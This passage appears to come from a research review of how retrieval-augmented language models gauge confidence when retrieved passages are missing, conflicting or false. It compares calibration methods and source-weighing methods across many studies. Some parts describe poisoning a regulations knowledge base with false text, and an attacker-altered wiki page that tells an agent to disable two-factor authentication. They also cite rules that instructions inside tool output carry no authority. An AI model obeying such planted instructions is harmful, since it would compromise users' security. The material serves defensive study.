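The vertical bar means "given that the claim is". Suppose a passage is 70% likely to be true and the model reads it correctly 98% of the time. The first product is 0.98 × 0.70, or 0.686. The second is at most 0.02, because the model misreads the passage only 2% of the time, and a misreading is seldom right by luck. The model should therefore be about 69% confident. If it states 98%, it is giving only the probability that it read the passage correctly, and its confidence in the answer is 29 points too high. Better reading would barely change the correct figure, because even a model that never misread anything should be only 70% confident.

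The 70% is hard to estimate. Fadeeva and colleagues built a method called FRANQ on their formula. A separate program estimates whether the passages support a claim. If they don't, FRANQ uses the probability the model gives the claim without the passages. If they do, it uses the probability with them or, for short answers, measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. This can catch an error when the model picks the wrong name out of a true passage, but not when the passage is clear and false, because the model would be just as certain of what it had read.

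FRANQ then adjusts its scores to match how often claims in a labeled training set were true. If 30% of the training passages were false, this step would lower its confidence in supported claims equally for accurate and false pages. Fadeeva and colleagues tested long answers using Wikipedia passages, which they chose for their reliability, so the results provide little evidence about false pages.

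### When the passages lack the answer

Zhou and colleagues tested how calibration changes when a search finds the answer and when it doesn't. They asked a Llama model questions in English and a Qwen model questions in Chinese, both with about seven billion parameters. The table gives Brier scores for confidence, measured by how much a model's repeated answers agree.

| Passages in the prompt | English | Chinese |
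|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 without the answer | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 with the answer, 9 without | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 1 with the answer, 19 without | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| 5 with the answer, 5 without | 0.010 | 0.150 |

Calibration was worse when no passage contained the answer and much better when one of the ten passages did. Adding ten more useless passages then made almost no difference. Stated confidence percentages followed this pattern less consistently. With one of the prompts, the English calibration score (lower is better) improved from 0.445 to 0.139 when the researchers added ten useless passages, but worsened to 0.208 when one of the ten contained the answer.

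The improvement with a good passage probably comes more from higher accuracy than from better judgment of uncertainty. In a related test, Qwen2.5 7B was right on 41% of the questions it attempted without passages, 17% with ten useless passages, and 86% when one of the ten contained the answer. Confidence of 85% would be far too high with only useless passages but about right when one contained the answer. Zhou and colleagues also found that models given one good passage were underconfident on most kinds of question, which is what we would expect if accuracy had risen more than confidence.

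The Brier scores leave out questions the models declined to answer, and useless passages made them decline more often. Given ten such passages, Qwen declined about a third of the questions it could answer without any passages. More importantly, the useless passages were irrelevant rather than false, so the study shows only how models react to missing evidence.

Liu and colleagues found poor calibration with ordinary search results too. In January 2026 they tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and two reasoning models from DeepSeek. Each model received three Wikipedia passages per question and stated its confidence as a percentage. Average ECE across four question sets ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. Calibration was even worse without retrieval. With a plain prompt, adding keyword search results lowered Llama's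 ECE from 0.54 to 0.46, and the other three models improved by similar or larger amounts. Liu and colleagues suggest that related text helps a model gauge the limits of its knowledge. ECE may also have fallen because the passages made more of the models' confident answers correct.

Partial evidence may increase a model's overconfidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Lathkar's finding that, when a question requires several facts, confirming one of them can make confident wrong answers more common, and complete evidence then makes them rarer.

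### When the passages are false

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of false text by replacing the search results with passages of known types. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the false passages, which were on the right subject but gave a specific, plausible wrong answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four question sets and the possible positions of the true passage.

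| Passages | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 true | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 1 true, 2 related but uninformative | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 1 true, 2 irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 1 true, 2 false | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| False only | 0.78 | 0.42 |

Adding two false passages to the true one raised expected calibration error (ECE) fivefold. In the tests Liu and colleagues examined most closely, the models chose one side of the contradiction and stated about the same average confidence as they did with the true passage alone.

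When all the retrieved passages were false, the model's confidence and accuracy differed by 78 percentage points on average. The AUROC was below 0.5, which means the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. A user who checked only the low-confidence answers would have caught fewer errors than one who checked the same number at random.

That last row is closest to the case where nothing in the text reveals the error, although some of the false passages may have contradicted one another. This isn't a concern for StrategyQA, one of the four question sets, because its answers are all yes or no, so every false passage must support the same wrong answer. Llama's ECE there was 0.65 with only false passages and 0.05 with a single true one.

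*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar failure in a specialized system. Researchers planted false text in a collection of construction regulations and asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The false text lowered the model's confidence somewhat, with top ratings falling from 95% to 75% of its answers. But the share of top-rated answers that were correct also fell, from 91% to 62%. With the false text present, the ratings distinguished correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.49).

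Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't reliably reveal that retrieved text has misled it. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, looked at questions on which retrieval turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Nearly all the uncertainty measures they tested fell on these questions, when a good measure should have risen. One measure, which roughly counts how many different answers a model gives when asked repeatedly, fell from 2.9 to 1.8 after retrieval in one setting. The models gave the wrong answer more consistently than they had given the correct one, which fits Yigit-Sert's finding that false passages made wrong answers more assertive.

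All these models were small or old, apart from the one in the construction study. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested six OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and o3, on a miniature internet of 15,476 invented articles across 77 websites. The models could search and read without limit before giving an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. The events were fictional, so the models had to rely on the articles. In half the runs, Shah and Ozgur put one false article, supported by made-up statistics or studies, at the top of the first search results. Several true articles contradicted it, and a trial with people confirmed that the answer could be found from the articles.

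GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18%. Its confidence should have fallen by a similar amount, but the models remained highly confident when they were wrong and rarely searched further when the articles disagreed. Stronger models are now available, but the result still makes it unlikely that only small models are overconfident.

### How NOVA trains a model to notice conflict

Liu and colleagues then tried to train the overconfidence away. Their method, NOVA, rests on three rules. If the passages contradict one another, the model should answer from its own knowledge and state how confident it is in that. If one passage offers an answer, or several offer the same one, the model should use it. If none does, the model should again rely on its own knowledge. The training has five steps:

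1. Take questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts, and give each one three passages. Some groups contain the true passage and at least one false one, some the true passage and useless ones, and some only useless ones.
2. Have the model answer each prompt 16 times, which produces 96,000 responses. In each response it classifies the passages, decides whether they conflict, applies the rules, and gives an answer and a percentage.
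3. Discard responses that are unreadable, misjudge the passages or don't visibly apply the rules. For Llama, this left 28,790.
4. For each question, keep the response with the lowest Brier score. A correct answer with 90% confidence (0.01) beats a wrong one with 20% (0.04), which in turn beats a wrong one with 90% (0.81).
5. Balance the three kinds of passage group, which leaves 1,945 examples, and train the model on them.

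The model thus learns from its own best responses rather than by imitating a stronger one. In one example, Llama was asked for the home planet of an alien in *The Simpsons*. The true passage gave Rigel VII, and two false ones gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, Llama chose Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. Afterwards it gave another wrong answer, "Xenon Prime", but warned the user by noting the contradiction and reporting only 10% confidence.

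Averaged over the four models, NOVA reduced ECE from 0.41 to 0.30. Liu and colleagues call this an improvement of 10.9%, meaning 0.109 on the ECE scale, so the relative reduction is about 27%. Putting the rules in the prompt without training produced about half of this reduction. Training on the answers and percentages alone, without the reasoning about passages, did not improve ECE on average. The gain was larger with passages from a real search, where ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30. Accuracy rose by one or two points in three models and fell by about five in Llama.

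An ECE of 0.30 is still poor, and NOVA has a more basic limit. Its rules depend on whether the passages agree, not on whether they are true. The prompt classes a passage as highly relevant if it gives an answer, "regardless of whether the suggested answer is correct or not". If one page gives 1986 for the Marley museum and another gives 1987, the trained model should become less confident. If the search finds only one page, or three, and all of them give 1987, under the rules the model should adopt that year.

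The training doesn't correct for this, because every group with a false passage also contains the true one. Liu and colleagues tested Llama on false passages alone before training but report no such test afterwards. There is therefore no evidence that NOVA's gains on errors contradicted by another passage extend to plausible falsehoods that no other passage disputes.

### Rewarding appropriate confidence

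CalibraRL, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Each response that gives an answer earns

reward = 2y − 1 − 0.5(c − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the average token probability. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.995. A wrong one earns −1.405 with 90% confidence but only −1.045 with 30%, so the model loses more for a confident error.

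The reward for abstaining depends on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. It is about 0.44 if one was right and five were wrong, and about -0.44 if five were right and one was wrong. This discourages the model from declining questions it can usually answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with five Wikipedia passages per question. Average ECE over three question sets fell from 0.35 to 0.24. ECE covers only the questions a model answers, and CalibraRL also changed how many questions the models answered. On Natural Questions, the published scores imply that Llama abstained on 61% of questions after training, compared with 36% when it was only instructed to abstain if unsure. Correct answers stayed at about 27% of all questions, while wrong ones fell from 37% to 12%. This is a benefit because the answers the model gave up were mostly wrong,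 but users also got fewer answers.

Zhang and colleagues planted no false passages in either training or testing. When the passages come from Wikipedia, relying on them usually earns the reward, so training does little to teach the model to doubt them. But the reward compares the answer with an answer key, not with the passage, so if the training passages included plausible falsehoods, repeating them confidently would lower the model's reward. It is an open question whether the model would then learn to recognize false pages or just become less confident about all pages.

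### Changing the wording or the prompt

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, found that models using knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things, were overconfident when the retrieved links were incomplete or unreliable. Their method for estimating confidence needs no training. The model answers once, then answers again after being told to assume that the answer was wrong because the evidence was poor, and again after being told to assume that it was wrong because the model misused the evidence. An answer's confidence is the share of the three attempts that produced it.

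Ren and colleagues report better calibration on two question sets. However, both follow-up prompts send the model back to the same retrieved text. If that text consistently supports one false answer, the model may well give that answer all three times, and the method would then assign it 100% confidence.

Retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration (Yeh and colleagues, May 2026) rewords an answer so that its hedges express the right amount of confidence. The method retrieves hedging phrases rather than evidence. It first estimates the model's confidence, for example from agreement among 20 repeated answers, then corrects the estimate with a formula fitted to answers already known to be right or wrong. If answers with 90% agreement were right only 60% of the time, the formula lowers 90% to about 60%. Finally, it looks up phrases that readers would take to mean roughly 60%, and a language model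 rewrites the answer with them.

When the method estimated confidence from agreement among a model's repeated answers, it reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on three question sets, averaged over five models. It also did better than telling a model to hedge. But Yeh and colleagues did not test it with false passages, and they acknowledge that its quality depends on the confidence estimate. A false page can lead a model to give the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20, and the method would then choose the same phrase as it would for a true page with that level of agreement.

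## Whether a model should follow a source it has reason to doubt

A model that doubts a page still has to decide what to write. Suppose a user supplies a page that gives 1987 as the opening year of the Marley museum, and the model is fairly sure the museum opened in 1986. It could answer 1987 because the page gives that year, or 1986 because that is more likely to be right. Or it could report that the page gives 1987, explain why it doubts this, and let the user decide.

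### The case for each policy

One argument for following the text is that the user chose it. Someone who uploads a document usually has a reason for picking it, and may know something the model doesn't, such as that the company changed its policy last week. The text may also be newer than the model's training data. And when an answer follows the text, anyone can check it by comparing the two. If the model mixes in its own knowledge, a reader who spots a difference can't tell whether the model corrected an error or made one.

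These arguments are stronger for an uploaded document than for a web search. No user chose Germain's hot-dog page. A search engine did.

The argument for giving the answer most likely to be true is that users usually want it. A person who asks when the museum opened wants the year, not a summary of one page. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call this goal *situated faithfulness*, meaning that a model should rely on its own knowledge when that is correct or the text is unreliable, and on the text when the model is uncertain or the evidence is convincing. Most people in Ashkinaze and colleagues' survey wanted something similar. But the model may be wrong, and if it replaces the year on the page with its own without saying so, the reader won't know that the two disagreed.

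The case for reporting the doubt is that the model and the user have different information. The model may detect that a figure is unusual, while the user may know who wrote the document and be able to call them. The user can combine this information only if the answer mentions both the figure and the doubt. But reporting the doubt also gives the user more work, and some people ask a model because they can't judge the matter themselves.

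### FaithEval and situated faithfulness

FaithEval, which Ming and colleagues published in 2024, mostly rewards following the text. Its title gives an extreme example, a text in which "the moon is made of marshmallows". *aiXamine* (2025), a paper about a platform for testing model safety, describes the set as 4,992 pairs of a question and a text, in three groups with different scoring rules:

- If the text lacks the answer, the model should reply "unknown", even if it knows the answer.
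- If the text contradicts itself, the model should reply "conflict".
- If the text contradicts common knowledge, the model should give the answer in the text.

A model that reads the marshmallow text and answers "marshmallows" is therefore marked correct. This is a sensible way to test reading, because a model could answer a question about a true text from memory. A model gets credit in the "conflict" group for reporting a contradiction within the text, but it gets no credit for noticing that the text contradicts the facts.

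Huang and colleagues score the opposite behavior. They ask each question twice, once with a text that supports the correct answer and once with a text that supports a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote many of the false texts, but one question set, RedditQA, uses real Reddit posts whose factual mistakes human reviewers confirmed. The score is a simple average:

situated faithfulness = (accuracy with true texts + accuracy with false texts) ÷ 2

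The highest possible score is below 100%, since a false text can't help a model answer a question it can't already answer. The table gives the scores for a model that answers 70% of questions correctly closed-book and always reads accurately. The last column shows how often it would be right if 95% of the texts it was given were true.

| Policy | With true texts | With false texts | Situated faithfulness | Accuracy if 95% of texts are true |
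|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the text | 100% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| Always ignore the text | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always choose the better answer | 100% | 70% | 85% | 98.5% |

By this score, a model that always ignored the text would beat one that always followed it, because half the texts in the test are false. In a collection where 95% are true, always following the text is far better than ignoring it, and perfect judgment about when to follow it would add only 3.5 percentage points. A model that rejected every false text but also rejected one true text in twenty, and answered wrongly whenever it rejected a true one, would be about 94% accurate, slightly worse than if it had followed every text. The case for situated faithfulness is therefore strongest where false texts are common or a single error has serious consequences.

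Huang and colleagues found that the models they tested, including GPT-4o, relied too heavily on the supplied text. This was probably partly because the basic prompt told the models to use the text. Methods that let the models weigh the text against their own knowledge raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

The same answer can pass one test and fail the other because the question means something different in each. In FaithEval, "What is the moon made of?" is in effect a question about what the text says, while Huang and colleagues treat it as a question about the moon. Luo and colleagues used FaithEval's texts but counted it as a success when a model kept its correct answer, which would be a failure under FaithEval's own rule for texts that contradict common knowledge.

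A model could do well on both tests if the prompt made clear which question to answer. Some models can switch between the two, as GPT-5.5 did when Jeripity Venkata changed the instruction. A low score on either test may therefore show only that the model interpreted the prompt the other way.

Neither test gives clear credit for an answer such as "The page gives 1987, but 1986 is more likely." Some automatic graders would penalize it. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a paper on detecting unsafe and unsupported answers, includes a grading prompt that fails an answer if it contradicts the supplied text or adds information beyond it. A warning that the text is probably wrong does both. Training a model with such a grader could teach it to omit these warnings.

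### A contract, a dose and a news report

Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of a lease that sets the rent at $2,400 a month and, two pages later, at $24,800 a year. Twelve payments of $2,400 come to $28,800, so one of the figures must be wrong. If the summary gives only the yearly figure, the tenant may budget $4,000 too little. If the model changes that figure to $28,800 without saying so, the summary gives a number that isn't in the lease, and the mistake could just as well be in the monthly rent. The tenant asked what the lease contains, so even a model that aims only at the truth should give both figures as written. Pointing out the mismatch also helps the tenant know what to ask the landlord.

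A wrong dose in a clinic's guideline can be dangerous, but ClashEval's question about olanzapine shows that a model can't safely follow its source every time or rely on its own knowledge every time. GPT-4o repeated the 45 mg dose from an altered page, but the answer it gave without the page, 20 mg, didn't match the original page either. If a nurse received "20 mg" with a citation to the guideline, she would also wrongly believe that the guideline gave that dose.

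The better answer reports that the guideline gives 45 mg, adds that this is higher than expected, and advises the nurse to check with a pharmacist before giving it. The model can write this without knowing the right dose, but it has to recognize that this one is suspicious. This is a serious limit, because Luo and colleagues found that models often fail to warn about plausible errors.

A model has the least reason to rely on its own knowledge for news from after its training. A model trained before Pope Leo's election may assign almost 100% probability to Francis being pope, but that probability applies to the time when its training text ended. If a search returns an article naming Leo as pope, the model should follow it. Adding a warning that the article conflicts with its training text would cast doubt on a true report for no good reason.

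The same model can't use its knowledge to catch a false report of a papal election. It has to consider the article's date and publisher, and whether other outlets have independently confirmed the news. If it finds only one report, it can name the outlet and say that it found no confirmation. It is then reporting doubt based on thin evidence rather than on its outdated memory.

Newer text isn't always better, as OpenAI (2025) unintentionally shows in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer, from a web search, is 6,972,807, attributed to the website Worldometer and United Nations data. OpenAI rejects an answer of 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, as probably out of date. But the first figure is 14% higher, far more than a country normally grows in three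 years. The difference in date probably doesn't fully explain the gap, and the census may be the better source. An answer with both figures would have been more useful than either alone.

### When caveats become noise

The main objection to reporting doubts is that users will stop reading them. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of which rely on a false page. If it warns about 80% of the false pages and 20% of the true ones, it gives 40 justified warnings and 190 needless ones. A user who checks them will find that the page was right about five times out of six, and may reasonably stop checking. OpenAI raised a similar concern in 2025, that AI agents asking permission for trivial steps "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

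Defenders of caveats can reply that a model should warn less often and more specifically. OpenAI's rule of thumb was to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and more so when the model is very unsure or a mistake would have serious consequences. That rule always calls for a warning about a doubtful dose, but may not call for one about a doubtful museum date in casual conversation. Specific warnings are also easier to act on. A nurse who reads "The guideline gives 45 mg, which is above the usual maximum" knows which figure to check, unlike one who sees only a notice under every answer that AI can make mistakes.

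This reply works only if the model can tell which pages deserve doubt. If the model in the example warned about half of the false pages and 2% of the true ones, 25 of its 44 warnings would be justified. That is a much larger share than before, but the model would miss 25 false pages instead of 10. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the original 230 warnings people would have read. For doses, where one missed error can kill, a developer might reasonably accept more false alarms.

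### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's clearest rules about retrieved text concern instructions. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, instructions inside quoted text, attached files and the output of tools such as web search have no authority by default. The model must treat them as information unless the user or the application's developer has told it to follow them. OpenAI added that "a random web page should not be trusted at all".

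That sentence is about whether a model should obey commands on a page, such as a hidden instruction to include a certain link, though it sounds like a rule about false pages. A page that gives 1987 for the Marley museum contains no command, so the rule doesn't settle whether the model should believe it.

For factual questions, OpenAI told its models in the same document to focus on evidence from reliable sources, which puts accuracy ahead of agreement with the supplied text. It also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It suggested hedges such as "If my sources are correct". It asked models not to express uncertainty as a percentage unless the user or developer requests one, so ordinary users would seldom see the confidence figures that researchers measure.

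OpenAI favored having the model report its doubts about a text when following it could cause damage. In one example, a user asks the model to carry out the security instructions on an internal company wiki page that an attacker has altered. In the approved response, the model reports that the page contains ordinary policy updates but also instructions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. It warns that the page may be compromised and asks the user to confirm before it changes anything.

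A developer can still require a model to follow the supplied text, because OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users'. But under the 2025 Spec, deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding was a lie of omission, and only an explicit instruction could permit it. "Answer only from the documents" restricts the model's sources but doesn't explicitly tell it to hide a doubt, so it is unclear whether a model under that instruction should warn a nurse about a suspicious dose.

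OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the new version's five core values is honesty and transparency, which includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty.

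A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers context, which includes files, tool results and earlier conversations. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a German article on the update, quotes its rule that a model shouldn't use or mention context "merely because it is available". The model should weigh how useful the context is against the risk that it is out of date or that the model has misread it. Most of Cornelißen's examples concern personal information, but one resembles the problem of a doubtful document. If the bank details on a bill have changed, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask the user before paying.

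The update also supports leaving the final decision to the user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage under which the model may raise overlooked considerations but shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. That passage is about the user's aims, not about facts, so it supports reporting a doubt only by analogy. Mowshowitz also finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, which suggests that commands on web pages still have no authority of their own.

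These documents describe how models are meant to behave, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reported that the later GPT-5 models' compliance with an earlier version was in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. That test used text-only prompts and left out agentic settings, in which a model uses tools such as web search on its own, so the figure is a poor guide to how the models treat doubtful pages they have found themselves.

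## Methods that make a system weigh its sources

A model can correct or warn about a false page only if something makes it treat the page as possibly wrong. Adding the passages to the prompt often isn't enough. Since 2024 researchers have tried having the system compare answers from different sources, adjusting the model's word probabilities, retraining the model, and getting it to decline to answer more often. All these methods need testing with good text as well as misleading text.

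### Comparing two answers

Huang and colleagues, who set the goal of situated faithfulness, tested several versions of a simple procedure. The model answers the question closed-book, then answers it again from the supplied text, following the text even if it seems wrong. The final choice between the two answers can work in several ways:

- The model judges whether its own answer is correct. If it judges that it is, the system keeps that answer, and otherwise it uses the text's answer.
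- The model judges whether the text is correct, and the system uses the text's answer only if the verdict is yes.
- The system keeps the model's own answer if the model gave it a probability above a threshold, such as 50%.
- The model writes out how it knows its own answer and whether the text fits the facts it knows, then chooses.

These methods usually take only two or three calls to the model instead of one. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model answered 82% of them correctly closed-book.

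| Method | With true text | With false text |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt as usual | 96% | 12% |
| Model judges the text | 92% | 47% |
| Model judges its own answer | 89% | 72% |
| Probability threshold | 90% | 77% |
| Written reasoning | 92% | 71% |

Each method lost a few correct answers when the text was true and gained many more when it was false. Judging the text helped least, and Huang and colleagues conclude that models judge the reliability of their own knowledge better than that of outside text.

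These methods work well on trivia questions because the model already knows most of the answers. On questions from ClashEval, however, GPT-4o mini answered only 20% correctly without a source text. Having it write out its reasoning raised its accuracy from 12% to 17% when the text was false, and lowered it from 85% to 82% when the text was true.

Written reasoning worked well for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the probability threshold worked better for the smaller Llama 3 8B. When asked which city Richard Daley was mayor of for 21 years, Llama correctly wrote that Richard J. Daley ran Chicago from 1955 to 1976. It then wrote that it had no information about whether a Daley had been mayor anywhere else, and answered Philadelphia, the city given in the false text.

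### Sorting several passages

Real searches return several pages, which may disagree with one another as well as with the model. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, proposed a method for this case that needs no training:

1. The model writes a short passage from its own knowledge, or none if it has nothing reliable to write. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one for about 69% of questions.
2. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or retrieved. The model then sorts them into groups that agree and discards irrelevant ones.
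3. The model gives one answer for each group and picks the most reliable, considering where the passages came from, how many agree and how thorough they are.

In one example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage and one retrieved page named Zachary Levi, while four other pages named Jason Lee. The system correctly answered Jason Lee.

The researchers tested Astute RAG with ten Google results per question. On 19% of questions, either Claude's closed-book answer or its ordinary retrieval answer was correct, but not both. The closed-book answer was right in 47% of these cases and the retrieval answer in 53%, so always preferring one source would have been right only about half the time. Astute RAG got about 80% of them right. Over all questions, it raised Claude's accuracy from 55.5% to 61.7% and that of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 53.7% to 59.2%. It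 didn't lose accuracy when the search results were good, and it used less than 5% more tokens than ordinary retrieval.

Astute RAG also came close to closed-book accuracy when none of the retrieved passages helped, while ordinary retrieval fell more than 50 points below it. But unhelpful passages are easier to handle than passages that agree on a falsehood. Removing the source labels lowered Gemini's accuracy only from 59.2% to 58.6%. The labels distinguish memory from retrieved text but don't indicate how reliable a website has been. The method also counts how many passages agree, so copies of the same false claim can mislead it.

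*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes MADAM-RAG, a method designed to keep a well-supported minority answer from being lost among many pages. Each document goes to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary with its reasons. The agents read the summary and may revise their answers. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer. With five documents, three rounds take 18 calls to the model, compared with one for ordinary retrieval.

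For example, if the question is when Michael Jordan was born, one document may give 1963 for the basketball player, another 1956 for the professor of the same name, and an altered document may give 1998. The right response gives both true dates and leaves out the false one. Astute RAG does badly on such questions because it selects one best answer. On a set of ambiguous questions, GPT-4o mini scored 15% with Astute RAG, 51.5% with all the documents in one prompt, and 63% with MADAM-RAG.

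MADAM-RAG raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 27.3% to 43.1% on FaithEval questions whose documents contradict one another. It raised accuracy only from 32.6% to 34.4% on a harder set, which the researchers built to resemble real searches by mixing ambiguous questions with false and irrelevant documents.

The researchers also tested questions that had two correct answers, each supported by one document, after adding one, two or three documents that supported the same false answer. Accuracy fell by 46% for both ordinary retrieval and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but remained the highest of the three. Its agents are copies of one model and see only the documents and the summary, so their debate can reveal a weak argument but adds no new evidence about which document is true.

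### Choosing by probability

The remaining methods that need no training work with token probabilities instead of asking the model to explain its choice. TrustMargin, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *TrustMargin*, chooses between two finished answers, the closed-book answer D and the answer R that the same model gave with retrieved passages. It uses the average log-probability per token, written ℓ below, that the model assigns to each answer after different prompts:

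M = [ℓ(R | question) − ℓ(D | question)] + 0.5 · [support(R) − support(D)]

support(y) = ℓ(y | question and passages) − ℓ(y | passages alone)

The first bracket measures how plausible the retrieved answer is to the model without any passages. The second measures how much the question raises each answer's probability when the passages are included. Subtracting the probability given the passages alone discounts names that are merely prominent in the text. The system uses R if M is above −1.5 and keeps D otherwise.

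Suppose D is 1986, R is 1987, and the model assigns 1986 about seven times the probability of 1987 closed-book. The first bracket is then −2.0. If support is 2.5 for 1987 and 0.5 for 1986, M is −2.0 + 0.5 × 2.0, or −1.0, and the system answers 1987. If the model had assigned 1986 twenty times the probability, the first bracket would be −3.0 and M would be −2.0, so the system would keep 1986. A false passage that clearly answers the question can produce the same support as a true one, so only the first bracket protects against it.

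Xu and colleagues tested TrustMargin, which chooses between a model's closed-book answer and its answer with retrieval, on small Llama models. The questions required combining several facts, and the retrieved text came from ordinary Wikipedia searches. The 8B model's average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 37.3 closed-book, 36.3 with retrieval and 42.6 with TrustMargin. Always choosing the better answer would have scored about 50.2, so TrustMargin achieved 41% of the possible gain over closed-book answers. It chose the better answer 76% of the time when that was the retrieved answer, but only 60% of the time when it was the closed-book answer. The method requires generating two answers and making six probability calculations, and it can't help when both answers are wrong.

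Intent-guided decoding acts while the model is writing. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, designed it to handle the two meanings a question can have, depending on whether the user wants the text's answer or the true one. At every token, the system calculates what the model would write next under the user's original prompt, under an instruction to follow the text, and under an instruction to answer from memory. It combines them like this:

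p(next token) ∝ p_user · (p_text / p_memory)^λ

A positive λ moves the answer toward the text, and a negative λ moves it toward the model's own knowledge. Suppose the original prompt gives 1987 a 60% chance and 1986 a 40% chance, the text version favors 1987 by nine to one, and the memory version favors 1986 by the same ratio. The probability of 1987 rises to 93% with λ = 0.5, and the probability of 1986 rises to 86% with λ = −0.5.

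The system sets a new λ for each token. It first gives the text a weight of 90% if the user asked for an answer strictly from the text, or 30% if the user asked for the truth. It then shifts weight toward whichever version predicts the next token with more certainty. When the text and memory versions agree, λ stays near zero. When the model's own answers vary with the wording of the question, the system shifts less weight toward memory.

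Before any of this, a filter handles the clearest cases. The model answers from memory under three differently worded prompts. The system outputs the model's own answer directly if the three answers mostly agree and the model, working from memory, assigns its answer at least three times the probability of the text's. As a safeguard, the user's original prompt must also not favor the text's answer.

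Because the memory version averages three prompts, the system makes five predictions for every token instead of one. Like TrustMargin, it also needs access to the model's probabilities, so an outside developer can't add either method to a product that hides them.

### The August 2026 comparison

Jin and colleagues compared their method with several of the others on five models with publicly available weights. They used six sets of 500 questions, three in which the supplied text supports the correct answer and three in which it supports a false one. In the prompt, they warned the model that the text might be misleading and told it to put the truth first.

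The warning alone did little. On NQ-Swap, a set of search questions with altered texts, Qwen2.5 14B answered 91.5% of the questions correctly without a text, but only 42.0% when given the misleading text and the warning.

The first number in each table cell is the average accuracy on the three sets with good text, and the second is the average on the three sets with misleading text.

| Method | Qwen3 32B | Qwen2.5 14B | Phi-4 14B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
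|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 43 / 70 | 45 / 82 | 42 / 61 | 45 / 67 | 43 / 60 |
| Text and warning only | 85 / 17 | 86 / 30 | 81 / 33 | 84 / 36 | 72 / 13 |
| Model judges the text | 77 / 30 | 68 / 51 | 71 / 44 | 48 / 58 | 69 / 25 |
| Model judges its own answer | 60 / 64 | 70 / 57 | 62 / 50 | 67 / 53 | 55 / 37 |
| Confidence threshold | 54 / 66 | 60 / 70 | 59 / 53 | 54 / 51 | 54 / 46 |
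| Written reasoning | 17 / 9 | 15 / 7 | 10 / 2 | 9 / 13 | 26 / 27 |
| MADAM-RAG | 70 / 60 | 63 / 56 | 67 / 55 | 59 / 33 | 56 / 32 |
| Intent-guided decoding | 82 / 66 | 81 / 74 | 77 / 57 | 80 / 59 | 69 / 43 |

Several methods did better with either misleading or good text but worse with the other. In Qwen2.5 14B, the confidence threshold raised accuracy with misleading text from 30% to 70% but lowered accuracy with good text from 86% to 60%. Having the model judge the text preserved more of Qwen3's accuracy with good text but corrected few of its errors with misleading text. With Llama, MADAM-RAG did worse than the plain prompt with both kinds of text. Its designers built it for documents that disagree, and it has less conflicting evidence to use when the supplied text supports a single false answer.

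Intent-guided decoding had the best balance in all five models, gaining 23 to 48 percentage points with misleading text and losing two to five with good text.

Such a trade is worthwhile only if the text is misleading often enough. If a method gains G points with misleading text and loses L with good text, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of misleading texts exceeds L / (L + G). For Qwen2.5 14B, this break-even share is about 10% for intent-guided decoding, 40% for the confidence threshold and 47% for MADAM-RAG. These figures are rough because the good and misleading sets contain different questions. Even so, most of these methods would probably lower accuracy in a well-kept document collection, where far fewer than 40% of the texts are false.

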